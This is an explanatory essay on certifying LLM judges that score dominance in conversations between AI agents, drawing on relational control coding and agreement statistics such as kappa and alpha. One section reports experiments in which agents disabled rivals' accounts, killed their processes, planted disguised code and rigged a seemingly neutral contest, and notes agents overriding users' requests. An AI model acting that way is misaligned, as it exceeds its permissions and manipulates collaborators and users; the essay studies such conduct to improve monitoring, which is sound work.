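# Can agreement with human coders certify LLM judges that score dominance in conversations between AI agents?

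## What would it mean to certify a judge that scores dominance?

Content analysis is the systematic coding of text into categories under written rules, so that others can repeat the work. Communication researchers use it to find out, for example, how much of a newspaper's coverage goes to violent crime. Lacy, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis*, cite a survey of three leading communication journals in which 23% of 2,534 articles from 1985 to 2010 involved the method. Researchers now leave much of the coding to large language models, and some of the text these models code comes from other models working together. Researchers code this text for dominance, among other things, meaning whether one AI agent gets its way over another by command, pressure or control.

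Content analysts' standard test for this sort of coding is to compare it with the labels that human coders give the same text. When an LLM judge scores dominance, the value of passing this test depends on what the labels are for.

### Codebooks, coders and reference labels

The written rules form the codebook, which contains a definition of each category, rulings on borderline cases and usually some examples. One rule in a codebook for control might be to mark every message in which one agent tells another what to do. The researcher also has to choose the unit of coding, the stretch of text that gets one label. It can be a sentence, a message, a pair of messages or a whole conversation. Sometimes coders mark out the passages themselves. Krippendorff points out in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that they can then agree on the label but disagree about where the passage starts and ends.

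*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) borrows from political science a two-step account of how researchers turn a concept into a codebook. They first narrow a background concept, the loose set of meanings around a word like "democracy", to the one formulation their study will use. They then write rules for spotting that formulation in text. "Dominance" is at least as vague as "democracy". It can include bossiness, threats, superior rank and quietly doing what one likes, and a codebook that covers one of these may leave out the rest.

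Human coders then apply the codebook. Krippendorff requires that they work only from the same written instructions, that they not talk to each other about the task, and that other people with ordinary qualifications could take their place. If coders discuss the hard cases or settle them by consensus, their agreement goes up, but it no longer shows whether strangers could repeat the coding. Repeatability matters because the exercise is a test of the codebook. Lacy and colleagues likewise say that the aim is to find out whether the protocol yields consistent labels no matter who applies it, although it is easy to think of reliability as a property of the coders.

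Researchers can test an automated coder against the labels that people produce this way. These labels are usually called a "gold standard", which slightly overstates how far they can be trusted. Krippendorff notes that trusted standards for coding are rarely available, and that a body of text would not need coding if a standard already covered all of it.

### LLM judges and model-agent transcripts

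An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to label or score text. Often the instructions are simply the codebook. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studies how models respond when a user disagrees with them. The researchers put their codebook in the judge's prompt and also gave it to a human expert, who labelled 320 of the same responses.

A model-agent transcript is the record of messages that AI agents exchange while they work or talk together. LLM judges already read such transcripts. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) put a model into a small team where one teammate follows a script and causes trouble, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut. After each message from the model, LLM judges choose a label from a short list, such as "complies", "challenges" or "hedges", and the label determines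 the scripted teammate's next line. When a teammate pressed for its own share of a deal and threatened to walk out, the leading models reached the best deal for the team in only 14% of conflicts.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an August report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows most clearly why it matters which agent controls which. In one experiment, three copies of the same model each had to rewrite a piece of server software in a different programming language. None knew at the start that the others existed. Over four hours, the agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that found and killed rival processes, and planted code disguised as another agent's. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by outcome. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and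 by truce if all agreed to a resolution. The rest were never resolved. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved.

These categories describe endings, and an ending can hide a good deal of control. In some of the Mythos runs an agent first locked the others out, then reversed the lockout, and the episode settled into a truce. In several Mythos 5 episodes the agents agreed to a performance contest between the languages. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral and would probably favour Rust, and the losers gave up their own users' instructions with good grace. Nobody in that exchange had to give an order. To catch such things one needs labels on the messages as well as on the outcome, and with thousands of long transcripts a judge is the only affordable way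 to get them. (Anthropic defines its four outcomes but does not report who or what sorted the episodes into them.)

One agent directing others is not always harmful, though. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user an agent and saw some agents override other users' requests. But a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the group's results when the agents shared a budget. In another of Anthropic's experiments, where swarms of agents built a computer game, naming one agent chief executive and telling the rest to take assignments from it made little difference, and the games were bad either way. So even a correct dominance score does not by itself measure harm.

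### A chat of six messages

Suppose three agents named Planner, Coder and Reviewer share a software project. Planner opens with message 1: "Coder, drop the cache work and fix the login bug first." Coder answers in message 2, "OK, switching now." Message 3 comes from Reviewer: "I'd suggest we keep the cache work, the deadline is today." Planner replies in message 4, "No. Login first." Reviewer then writes message 5: "I've already merged the cache branch and locked the file." Message 6 is Coder's: "Understood, I'll wait." (To merge a branch is to make one's changes part of the shared code. A locked file is one that the others cannot edit.)

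Which of these messages dominate? It is worth picking an answer before reading on.

If dominance means giving orders, only messages 1 and 4 count, and Planner is the only dominant agent in the chat. If it means making a control attempt, that is, trying to direct another party or to define the terms of the exchange, messages 3 and 5 also count, because Reviewer tries to steer the work with a polite suggestion and then, more firmly, by locking a file. Planner and Reviewer then have two attempts each. If an attempt counts only when another agent accepts it, Coder accepts message 1 and, it seems, message 5, but Planner rejects the suggestion in message 3 and Reviewer responds to message 4 by locking the file. Planner and Reviewer then have one success each. If dominance means getting one's way, Reviewer is dominant, because the cache work is in the shared code and Coder is waiting.

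These readings are all plausible, but they disagree about which agent is dominant. The unit of coding also matters. A coder who labels each sentence would mark message 4 as a refusal followed by an order, while a coder who labels whole messages would give it a single label.

Message 5 poses another problem under any definition, because its meaning depends on why Reviewer locked the file an hour earlier. The same words are a status report if Reviewer locked it routinely, but announce a takeover if Reviewer did it to get round Planner. *Achieving Reliability*, a textbook chapter on coding verbal data, separates transparent phenomena, which outsiders can recognise, from opaque ones, which only those close to the conversation can interpret. Whether an interviewee mentions an author by name is transparent, whereas whether a speaker is deliberately lying may be something only the speaker can judge.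 Orders are near the transparent end, but control by accomplished fact is much more opaque. A human coder who sees only the chat, without the log of who locked what and when, is guessing much as the judge is.

### Repeatable, matching, valid

A researcher who reports that a judge "works" on transcripts like this one may be claiming that its labels are repeatable, that they match human labels, or that they measure dominance, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

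Reliability is the claim that repeating the coding would produce the same labels. Krippendorff distinguishes stability, where one coder gives the same labels on a second pass, from replicability, where independent coders with the same instructions give the same labels. Both can be tested in LLM judges, by running a judge twice or by giving its codebook to a different model. Wu and colleagues' two main judges chose the same label for 81% of messages, a figure calculated without any human labels.

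Wu and colleagues had two people label 40 messages without seeing the judges' answers, and the people chose the judges' label for 82.5% of them. Each person labelled a different 20 messages, so the check can't show how often two people would have agreed with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* does report this, because a second expert independently labelled 100 of the responses. When labelling what became of the disputed claim, judge and human reached a kappa of 0.52, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. The two experts reached only 0.54 with each other, so much of the disagreement between judge and human probably comes from the distinction itself.

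A mismatch with a human label doesn't by itself prove the judge wrong. Nakamura and colleagues give three possible explanations: the model is wrong, the human is wrong, or the text and the coding rule allow more than one defensible reading. The third applies to Message 3 until someone specifies in the codebook whether suggestions count. Krippendorff would classify a match with a trusted standard as the strongest form of reliability, which he calls accuracy. For dominance, it seems wiser to keep this match separate from reliability, because it is far from settled that the human labels deserve that trust.

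Labels are valid if they measure the concept they are supposed to measure. Lacy and colleagues call reliability necessary but not sufficient for validity, and improving one can reduce the other. Nakamura and colleagues observe that a rule that counts a keyword is easy to repeat but usually fails to capture the concept, while a rule that leaves more to the reader's judgment stays closer to the concept but is harder to repeat.

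The six messages show that a judge can satisfy some of the three claims and fail others. A crude judge that flags every message from Planner would flag messages 1 and 4 on each of a thousand runs. Human coders instructed to mark orders also choose 1 and 4, so the judge matches them on all six messages. But it responds only to the sender's name, and if Planner and Reviewer swapped names, it would flag messages 3 and 5 instead. The human coders applied their codebook without a mistake, but they also missed something, because the codebook didn't cover the locked file that left Coder with nothing to do.

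### Certified for what?

To certify a judge is to state, with justification, that people can rely on it for a named use, on a named kind of transcript, within a stated error. The definition includes the use because the same mistakes can be harmless in one job and ruinous in another. Wu and colleagues gave their judges a narrow job: the labels steer the scripted teammate, a third judge settles disagreements before that teammate gives way, and ordinary code decides whether the model passed. Two judges who differ on 19% of messages may well be good enough for that, but the same disagreement could matter much more if the labels themselves were the score.

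Counting control attempts in a large corpus is probably the use of a dominance judge that best tolerates errors, since a researcher who knows the judge's error rates can correct the total. Lacy and colleagues describe the arithmetic for keyword searches. If a search for articles on violent crime returns 55, of which 80% are relevant, but finds only half of the relevant articles that exist, the better estimate is 55 × 0.8 / 0.5, or 88. A researcher can correct a count of the judge's flags the same way, provided that the judge's error rates on the corpus match those in testing. The corpus also needs to be large. Lacy and colleagues cite earlier work that found the correction inaccurate for a day or a week of news coverage and better for a month or a year.

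Ranking models by dominance requires more than an accurate total. Suppose a judge recognises only orders, and every chat in the corpus is like the one above, with one model always playing Planner and another always playing Reviewer. The judge finds two of the four control attempts in each chat, so doubling its count gives the right total. But it ranks Planner's model higher, crediting it with two attempts per chat and Reviewer's with none, when each model made two. A certificate for ranking therefore has to show that the judge makes mistakes at similar rates for every model in the comparison, including models that take control politely or silently.

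The third use is to flag single transcripts, perhaps so that an operator can suspend an agent. Each error then affects a particular case, and there is no total in which errors might cancel or be corrected. Suppose 10 transcripts in 1,000 contain a real lockout, and the judge catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the others. The operator gets about 60 alarms, and about 50 of them are false. Many of the false alarms might be about a designated leader assigning the day's work.

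## What makes a message dominating?

Whether a leader's task assignments count as false alarms depends on how the codebook defines "dominating". Communication researchers faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when they wanted to find out who controlled conversations between husbands and wives. They built a scheme called relational control coding. The coder answers two questions about each message, without judging whether it is dominating, and a fixed table converts the answers into a classification of control.

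Ericson (1972), in *Relational Communication*, traces the idea to the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. In 1936 Bateson distinguished symmetrical exchanges, in which people mirror each other's behaviour, from complementary ones, in which one person's behaviour fits the other's, as when one leads and the other follows. Paul Watzlawick, Janet Beavin and Don Jackson built a general theory of communication on this distinction in 1967, but they gave no instructions for finding either pattern in a transcript. Ericson and his colleague Edna Rogers reworked an earlier scheme to provide them, and Rogers and Richard Farace published the standard version in 1975. Brauner, Boos and Kolbe (2018) still give the scheme a handbook chapter, *(Family) Relational Communication Control Coding System*, which includes a version for whole families.

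### Two codes and an arrow

The coder notes who is speaking and then records the grammatical form of the message, which can be an assertion, a question, a talk-over (an interruption), an unfinished utterance or something else. The next code is for what the message does to the one before it. McCarrick, Manderscheid and Silbergeld (1981), in *Gender Differences in Competition and Dominance during Married-Couples Group Therapy*, list ten possibilities:

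- Support: giving or seeking agreement, help or approval
- Non-support: disagreeing, rejecting or challenging
- Extension: carrying on from the previous message
- Answer: a definite reply to a question
- Instruction: telling someone what to do in the form of a suggestion
- Order: an unqualified demand
- Disconfirmation: ignoring or bypassing what the other person asked for
- Topic change: moving to a new subject in an appropriate way
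- Initiation: opening the interaction
- Other

Five forms and ten responses make 50 combinations, and the table gives each a direction. A one-up message moves towards controlling the exchange, a one-down message towards accepting the other party's control, and a one-across message does neither. In Ericson's version, 35 are one-up, 8 are one-down and 7 are one-across.

In the table, support is always one-down, while non-support, answers, instructions, orders, disconfirmations and topic changes are always one-up. Grammatical form matters mainly for extensions, which are one-across as assertions, one-down as questions and one-up as interruptions.

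In this tradition, control is a relation between messages, so the coder then compares each message's direction with that of the message before it. The pair is complementary if one message is one-up and the other is one-down, so that one party directs and the other goes along. It is symmetrical if both have the same direction, which can mean a struggle for control (two one-ups), mutual deference (two one-downs) or a neutral exchange (two one-acrosses). It is transitory if one message is one-across and the other is one-up or one-down.

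Ericson tried this on recordings of 56 couples in Dayton, Ohio, talking at home about nuclear attack, tornado warnings and whether a wife should have her own career. About 12% of the message pairs were complementary, with one spouse leading and the other following, and 29% were symmetrical, which leaves roughly six in ten transitory. He had expected complementary pairs to outnumber symmetrical ones.

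In his counts, the couples exchanged 9,961 messages, of which 14 were orders. By the translation table, about a quarter of all the messages were one-up, and two thirds of those were interruptions. Agents that send each other finished written messages cannot interrupt in this sense, so their transcripts lack the couples' most common type of one-up message. Orders are likely to be much more common among agents with a project to finish than they were among the couples.

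The rule about answers causes more trouble. When a wife in Ericson's sample asked what one does after a tornado, and her husband told her to contact the Red Cross, her question was coded one-down and his answer one-up. This made little difference to the totals, because answers were under 3% of the couples' messages. But an agent working for another agent may spend much of its time answering questions. If Planner asks which branch has the login bug and Coder names it, Planner is one-down and Coder one-up under the table's rules, which seems backwards if one wants to know who runs the project. A codebook for model-agent transcripts would have to drop this rule or narrow it, perhaps to answers that also settle what happens next.

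### The six messages in code

The chat between Planner, Coder and Reviewer comes out like this:

| Message | Form | What it does to the message before | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Planner | Assertion | Opens with an order | One-up |
| 2, Coder | Assertion | Support | One-down |
| 3, Reviewer | Assertion | Instruction | One-up |
| 4, Planner | Assertion | Non-support, then an order | One-up |
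| 5, Reviewer | Assertion | Non-support, or extension | One-up, or one-across |
| 6, Coder | Assertion | Support | One-down |

Message 1 would be one-up even if it were a greeting, because Ericson counted the first and last messages of every discussion as one-up. The rule is arbitrary, as he says. If the chat ended at message 6, the rule would make Coder's "Understood, I'll wait" a bid for control. The table is coded as if the chat continues after that message.

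Message 3 is a polite suggestion, but the scheme codes suggestions as one-up, just as it does demands. Message 4 is one-up both as a refusal and as an order. It is also a failed control attempt, because Planner demands that the login bug come first and Reviewer next reports that the cache work is already in. If message 5 is one-up too, messages 4 and 5 form a symmetrical pair and count as a struggle.

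Message 5 contains no order, suggestion or "no". A coder who reads it as resistance to message 4 will choose non-support, which makes it one-up in the table, so the scheme can register a takeover that isn't phrased as a command. But if the coder reads it as more news about the project, they will choose extension, and an assertion coded as extension is one-across. The wording allows both readings, and the scheme as written doesn't require coders to check the log, which could show which one is right.

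### Trying to control and succeeding

Edna Rogers, by then publishing as Rogers-Millar, gave the two ideas that the codes make it possible to separate their usual names. Rogers-Millar and Millar (1979), in *Domineeringness and Dominance*, define domineeringness by the one-up messages that a person sends and dominance by what the other person does in return. As formulas, for a speaker A and a partner B:

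domineeringness of A = A's one-up messages ÷ all of A's messages

dominance of A over B = A's one-up messages that B answers with a one-down ÷ all of A's one-up messages to B

A needs B's cooperation to be dominant, but not to be domineering. Rogers-Millar and Millar found that the two measures were associated with different patterns of role strain, satisfaction and style of interaction, and concluded that they are different phenomena. A possible reason is that someone who gives orders all day and is ignored scores high on domineeringness but zero on dominance.

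If message 5 counts as one-up, both of Planner's messages are one-up, so its domineeringness is 2 ÷ 2, or 1. Reviewer's is also 1, and Coder's is 0. To calculate dominance, we pool each agent's partners and treat the next message in the chat as the response. Planner had message 1 accepted and message 4 resisted, while Reviewer had message 5 accepted and message 3 resisted. Both score 1 ÷ 2, so they tie on both measures.

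If message 5 is one-across instead, Reviewer's domineeringness drops to 1 ÷ 2. Its dominance drops to 0, because its only remaining one-up message is the suggestion that Planner turned down. Planner's scores stay the same, so Planner is now clearly the dominant agent. The ranking therefore depends on whether one coder labels message 5 "resistance" or "news".

The formulas were made for two people, and a third agent complicates them. Reviewer sends message 3 directly after Coder's message 2, but is responding to Planner's message 1. Pairing message 3 with message 2 makes Reviewer appear to take charge of a submissive Coder, whereas pairing it with message 1 gives a clash between Reviewer and Planner. Computing dominance separately for each pair of agents also helps. It shows that Planner and Reviewer each have Coder's acceptance but neither ever gets the other's, which is more informative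 than two scores of one half. McCarrick and colleagues did something similar with their therapy groups of five couples, sorting the exchanges by, for instance, whether a man's wife or another woman answered him.

The second formula also involves a choice of denominator. Some researchers skip the division and report dominance as a count of accepted control attempts, which can rank agents differently. An agent that gives one order and is obeyed has a ratio of 1 and a count of 1, while an agent that gives ten orders and is obeyed on six has a ratio of 0.6 and a count of 6. Neither measure is wrong, but researchers should state which one they mean by "dominance".

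A further worry with AI agents is that the scheme treats words as evidence of submission. "OK, switching now" is one-down whether or not Coder switches. With married couples in a living room there was usually no other evidence, but agents leave records of what they did. If an agent replies "Understood" and carries on as before, its partner would still get full credit for dominance. A dominance score for agents should therefore check acceptance against the record of actions where there is one.

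### Orders from an agent with the right to give them

Suppose the project's instructions put Planner in charge of assigning tasks, so Planner is doing its job when it sends message 1. Message 1 is still coded as an order and message 2 as support for it, so Planner keeps a domineeringness of 1 and a dominance of one half. Relational control coding doesn't record who had the right to do what, so it gives Planner and Reviewer the same scores even though only Reviewer has gone outside its role.

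Other definitions of dominance treat the authorised planner differently. Many psychologists use the word for a lasting personality trait. The interpersonal circumplex, for example, arranges personalities around a circle, with one axis from dominance to submission and the other from love to hate, so a bossy friend and a bossy enemy are both dominant but sit at different points. Ericson gave his couples a personality questionnaire with a dominance scale and checked whether high scorers sent more one-up messages, which are attempts to take control. The correlation was 0.10 for husbands, 0.12 for wives and 0.14 for everyone together, none of them statistically significant. With 112 people, he could have missed a modest link, but a correlation of 0.14 means that questionnaire scores accounted for about 2% of the variation in one-up messages in these conversations.

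On this definition, an authorised planner's orders are poor evidence of dominance, because almost any model in that role would give them. Rogers and Jones (1975) (a different Rogers) reasoned that personality should be a primary influence on who leads and who follows when formal status is roughly equal. The equivalent test for agents would be to put Planner's model in Coder's role, or in a team with no leader, and see whether it still tries to direct the other agents.

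Dominance can also mean how someone comes across. An Institute for Public Relations summary of research on supervisors lists five components: influence, control of the conversation, poise, panache and self-assurance. Panache, a dramatic and expressive style, has little to do with who gets their way. If a judge's prompt asks only how dominant an agent seems, a confidently written status report could score above a quiet lockout. Planner's two curt messages might score high or low, and its authority would matter only to the extent that it affected the reader's impression.

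Some researchers distinguish dominance from power, which is the capacity to get one's way whether or not one uses it. If power comes with the role, the authorised Planner has it before sending any messages. How power affects behaviour is less clear. *Perceptions of power and interactional dominance*, a study of 97 couples, found that people who saw themselves as more powerful behaved more dominantly while solving a problem with their partner. But *Interpersonal Dominance in Relational Conflict*, a study of 47 couples by Dunbar, Bippus and Young, found that people who felt equal to their partners in power rated themselves most dominant, ahead of those who felt more powerful. The results don't directly contradict each other, since one concerns observed behaviour and the other self-ratings, but they make it risky to infer power from a count of commands.

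The second result has a plausible explanation. McCarrick and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people compete for dominance when there is a conflict and nobody's role settles who is in charge. A planner may likewise give many more orders when its team keeps ignoring it than when its authority is secure. If so, a rising domineeringness score could mean that the planner is losing authority.

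The last definition is based on who changes whose mind, regardless of manner or rank. An agent dominates if it changes the others' positions more than they change its own, which one can calculate if the positions are recorded before and after. By this standard, Planner's authority matters only if it changes the other agents' positions. Planner moved Coder at first but never moved Reviewer, and by the end Coder was waiting on Reviewer's lock. A planner that persuaded the others with good reasons would also score as dominant, however gently it put them, so the definition is a poor guide to pressure or coercion.

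For model-agent transcripts, I expect most confusion to arise because some coders excuse authorised orders without saying so, while others count them. It is better to label each control attempt first, whoever makes it, and then record separately whether the agent's role allowed it. An operator concerned about takeovers can then select the unauthorised attempts, and a researcher studying how hierarchical a team is can use them all. Combining the two judgments in one label would also require information that coders may not have, since the chat often omits the instructions that made Planner the leader.

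### What coders agreed on

Coders can learn to apply the scheme consistently. On three shared transcripts, Ericson's three coders gave the same full code 78% of the time. He then held another training session to address slips such as mislabelled speakers and the coding of sounds like "Mmm". On six further transcripts, agreement rose to 86%, though individual comparisons between two coders ranged from 68% to 100%. Agreement was 93% on grammatical form alone and 91% on the response to the previous message.

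Nine years later, McCarrick and colleagues cite the same 0.93 and 0.91 from Rogers's dissertation. Rogers worked on the same project, so the two reports probably describe a single check. The check is respectable, but it is rather weak evidence that other coders can be trusted with other kinds of talk. The figures are also raw percentages, not corrected for chance agreement, and a single code (an assertion that extends the previous message) covered 37% of everything the couples said.

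Coders who disagreed about form mostly disagreed about whether an utterance was finished, and Ericson notes that this almost never changed its direction. Disagreements about the response were mostly about whether a message was an extension or instead an answer, a support or a non-support. For an assertion, choosing any of those three over an extension changes the direction. The doubt about message 5 is of this kind, which trained coders had most often.

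### Do the codes match what people perceive?

Trained coders might all agree that a message is one-up when the people in the conversation would not see it that way. Joseph Folger and Alan Sillars raised this problem with relational coding in 1980. In *A Method for Establishing the Representational Validity of Interaction Coding Systems* (1981), Poole and Folger proposed a way to test for it. A scheme has representational validity if the functions it assigns to messages are among the meanings that participants commonly give them. They tried the method on three schemes for small-group decision making. The oldest, Robert Bales's Interaction Process Analysis from 1950, represented people's interpretations best, followed by a scheme for coding decision proposals and then by one based on more abstract sociological variables. They did not test relational control coding, but the ranking shows that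 schemes differ in representational validity, so each one has to be checked.

Heatherington (1988), in *Coding Relational Communication Control in Counseling*, tested whether the codes matched listeners' impressions of who was in control. She played recordings to 242 undergraduates in ten groups. Each group heard one of five conversations, each heavy in a single symmetrical or complementary pattern. The students believed they were hearing either a husband and wife or a counsellor and client. Their impressions generally fitted the codes for four of the conversations, but not for the fifth, which was one of the complementary types.

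Four out of five is encouraging, though conversations full of one pattern are easier to read than ordinary talk, where most pairs are transitory. The one failure involved complementary exchanges. A mismatch there affects the dominance score more than a mismatch over neutral small talk would, because the formula counts complementary pairs in which a one-down message follows a one-up. Heatherington took the results as a reason to modify the coding.

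Part of the trouble may be that people don't judge control by words alone. Siegel, Friedlander and Heatherington's *Nonverbal relational control in family communication* lists nonverbal acts that three separate samples of people recognised as gaining or giving up control. These acts accounted for more than twice as much of the variation in observers' perceptions as verbal behaviours did. AI agents have no posture or tone of voice, but they do lock files, revoke access and stop each other's processes. I know of no reason to assume the same ratio holds for these actions, but the method would carry over. One could show people a list of things agents do, ask which amount to taking control, and write the codebook around the actions most people pick.

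### Two schemes for the same thing

Comparing relational coding schemes with each other provides a different sort of evidence. Ellis (1976), in *An analysis of relational communication in ongoing group systems*, developed a rival to the Rogers and Farace scheme for groups that meet repeatedly. Both schemes grew out of the same theory, and their users claimed to measure the same thing. O'Donnell-Trujillo compared them in a 1981 paper also titled *Relational communication* and found that they produced different proportions of control codes, with weak agreement on individual acts.

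He attributed much of the mismatch to two causes, both of which would affect a codebook for agents. One is the unit of coding, since codes can't line up if two schemes divide the text in different places. Even users of the Rogers and Farace scheme differ on this. Ericson gave a message two codes if it responded in one way and prompted the next speaker in another, whereas McCarrick and colleagues gave each turn one code, based on its final part. Coding only the final part is tolerable when people speak in short turns, but a language model can agree, report progress, raise an objection and assign a task in a single message, and most of that would be lost.

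The other cause is that some schemes code the grammar of an utterance and others code what the speaker is doing with it. "Could you fix the login bug first?" is grammatically a question, but between colleagues it is usually an order. A scheme that relies on grammar will tend to code it as one-down, while one that relies on use will code it as one-up. Language models are often polite, so many of their control attempts might take this form.

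This is a stronger result than low agreement between two coders would be. If one judge reproduced every label from coders trained on the first scheme, and a second judge did the same for the other scheme, the two judges would still differ on which messages dominate as much as the schemes do. O'Donnell-Trujillo thought the prospect of combining research across the schemes was bleak unless researchers resolved the discrepancies. Fifteen years later, Lichtenberg and Wettersten (1996), in *Relational Control*, reviewed the use of these schemes in counselling and psychotherapy and found that the concept was still less clear and unified than researchers might like. They blamed inconsistent schemes and the different ways researchers turned the same codes into scores.

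### The defence of the codes

Rogers and Millar replied to the critics in 1982 with "a pragmatic answer", as their title put it. They argued that the codes were meant to describe the form of messages and how each follows from the last, not what the speakers perceive. People can follow a pattern without noticing it, much as they use grammar they couldn't explain. Watzlawick and his colleagues, as quoted by Ericson, had already limited their theory to "how and not why" an interaction works. On this view, the codes aren't wrong just because a husband who keeps giving way doesn't feel dominated.

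I find this persuasive for the first part of the procedure and less so for the rest. An observer can usually tell from the transcript whether a message is a question and whether it rejects the one before. But the table then classifies a definite answer as a move towards control and a question asking for more information as a move away from it. Nothing in the form of an answer makes it a move towards control. The classification is a claim about what messages mean between people, and if the people concerned regularly see it otherwise, that is evidence against the claim.

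The defence also narrows what the scores can support. If the codes describe form, a high score shows that an agent often sends certain kinds of messages, or that others often reply in certain ways. It doesn't show that anyone felt pressured or that the agent got its way. With agents, it also isn't obvious whose perception would count. One could ask Coder whether it felt pushed around by Reviewer, but its answer would be more text from a model, and a human operator reading the log may be the only person whose view has consequences.

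This affects which humans a judge should agree with. If its codebook follows Rogers and Farace, it should be compared with coders trained on that codebook, not with untrained readers. If it is supposed to flag what an operator would recognise as domination, it should be compared with untrained readers, because expert coders could all agree with it and all be wrong. A judge whose prompt only asks "is this message dominating?" has no coding table to follow, and its judgments are probably closer to those of Heatherington's undergraduates than to those of Ericson's trained coders.

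## How is agreement between coders measured, and when does the number mislead?

Comparing an LLM judge with any human coder starts with a table of counts. Suppose the two label the same 200 messages as dominating or not. Each flags 20 messages as dominating, including 12 that both flag.

| | Judge: dominating | Judge: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: dominating | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Human: not | 8 | 172 | 180 |
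| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The human and the judge give the same label to 12 + 172 = 184 of the 200 messages, so their raw agreement is 92%. If the human's labels are the reference, the judge's recall (the share of dominating messages it finds) is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. Its false positive rate (the share of other messages it wrongly flags) is 8 ÷ 180, or about 4%.

The judge would probably look much better to someone who saw only the 92% than to someone who saw only the 60%. Most of the agreement comes from the 172 messages that neither the judge nor the human flagged, and a judge can get those right without understanding dominance. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the human 90% of the time. The computational linguist Artstein gives a more extreme example, in which about 200 words in a text of over 19,000 report that a gene has a new name. Two annotators who each marked 200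 words, with none in common, would still agree on 98% of the text.

### What counts as chance

Chance-corrected coefficients measure how far two coders got from chance towards perfect agreement:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement coefficient is 1 if the coders agree on everything, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that. Observed agreement can be counted, but as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, chance agreement depends on an assumed model of how the coders would assign labels by chance, and the best-known coefficients use different models.

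Scott's pi, from 1955, estimates chance agreement by pooling both coders' labels. If p is the share of "dominating" labels in the pool, two labels drawn at random match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Here 40 of the 400 labels are "dominating", so p is 0.1 and chance agreement is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. Observed agreement is 0.92, so pi is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.56.

Cohen's kappa, introduced in 1960, uses a separate flagging rate for each coder. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if both coders flagged messages at random, each at their own rate. If the human's rate is h and the judge's is j, chance agreement is h × j + (1 − h) × (1 − j). Both rates are 0.1 here, so chance agreement is again 0.82 and kappa is also 0.56.

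Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement. Chance here means drawing labels from everything the coders assigned between them, regardless of what the messages contain. This is almost Scott's model, except that the first label doesn't go back into the pool before the second draw. For two coders and two labels the formula becomes

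alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d ÷ (n₁ × n₀)

where n is the number of labels (two per message), d is the number of messages on which the coders disagree, and n₁ and n₀ are how often they used each label. That gives 1 − 399 × 16 ÷ (40 × 360), or 0.56 once more. Alpha also copes with more than two coders and with missing labels, which helps if ten people each code part of a corpus.

Kappa, alpha and pi differ when the coders use the labels at different rates. A teaching exercise, *Intercoder Reliability*, has two coders classify five messages as one-up, one-across or one-down. The first coder's labels are down, down, down, up, up, and the second's are down, across, across, across, up. They agree on two of the five messages, or 40%, which gives a kappa of 0.25, an alpha of 0.18 and a pi of 0.09. Kappa is highest because the first coder never uses "across" and the second uses it for most of the messages.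 Kappa calculates chance agreement from each coder's own label rates, which gives 20%. Pi pools the two coders' labels, which gives 34%, so the same 40% agreement is only slightly better than chance.

Pi and alpha have one advantage over kappa for testing a judge. A judge that flags three times as many messages as the humans do is misapplying the codebook, but kappa partly reduces the penalty for this mismatch by lowering its estimate of chance agreement. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), communication researchers mostly use alpha and other fields mostly use kappa, though complaints about both have grown since 2013.

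Many evaluations of LLM judges still lead with raw agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human verdicts on which is better. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 85% of the human verdicts but had a kappa of only 0.51, and every judge's kappa was at least 34 points below its raw agreement. Correcting for chance probably explains only a small part of this gap. If "A", "B" and "tie" were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement on all the pairs would give a kappa of about 0.77. Raw agreement here leaves out pairs that the humans called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap may come from judges handling ties badly. Raw agreement and kappa are only comparable if they cover the same items.

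### Near misses on a scale

Dominance labels often have more than two levels. A judge might score messages from 0 to 4, or label them one-up, one-across or one-down, as in relational control coding. Ordinary kappa treats confusing one-down with one-up the same as confusing one-down with one-across, although the first mistake is clearly worse.

Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a cost and compares the average cost with the one to expect by chance:

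weighted kappa = 1 − observed cost ÷ expected cost

The penalty for a disagreement is proportional to the number of steps between the two labels under linear weights, and to the square of that number under quadratic weights. On a three-point scale, a two-step disagreement has a penalty of 1 under both, while a one-step disagreement has a penalty of 1/2 under linear weights and 1/4 under quadratic weights.

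In the five-message exercise, all three disagreements are one step apart. With linear weights, the observed weighted disagreement is 0.3, against 0.5 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 0.40. With quadratic weights, the values are 0.15 and 0.35, and kappa is 0.57. The same ten labels therefore give a kappa of 0.25 without weights, 0.40 with linear weights or 0.57 with quadratic weights, and reporting one of these values without naming the weights tells readers little. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a similar difference in real data. Two annotators rated the generality of legal issues drawn from court judgments, and kappa was 0.40 with linear weights and 0.48 with quadratic weights.

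Quadratic weights can make an important disagreement look trivial. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a quadratic kappa of 0.91 for ratings of how easily users can obtain and run a model. The raters' disagreements were all between levels 2 and 3, and the paper treats them as minor differences in calibration. That seems reasonable for a descriptive survey. But if an operator suspends any agent that scores 3 for dominance, the boundary between 2 and 3 is the only one that affects the decision.

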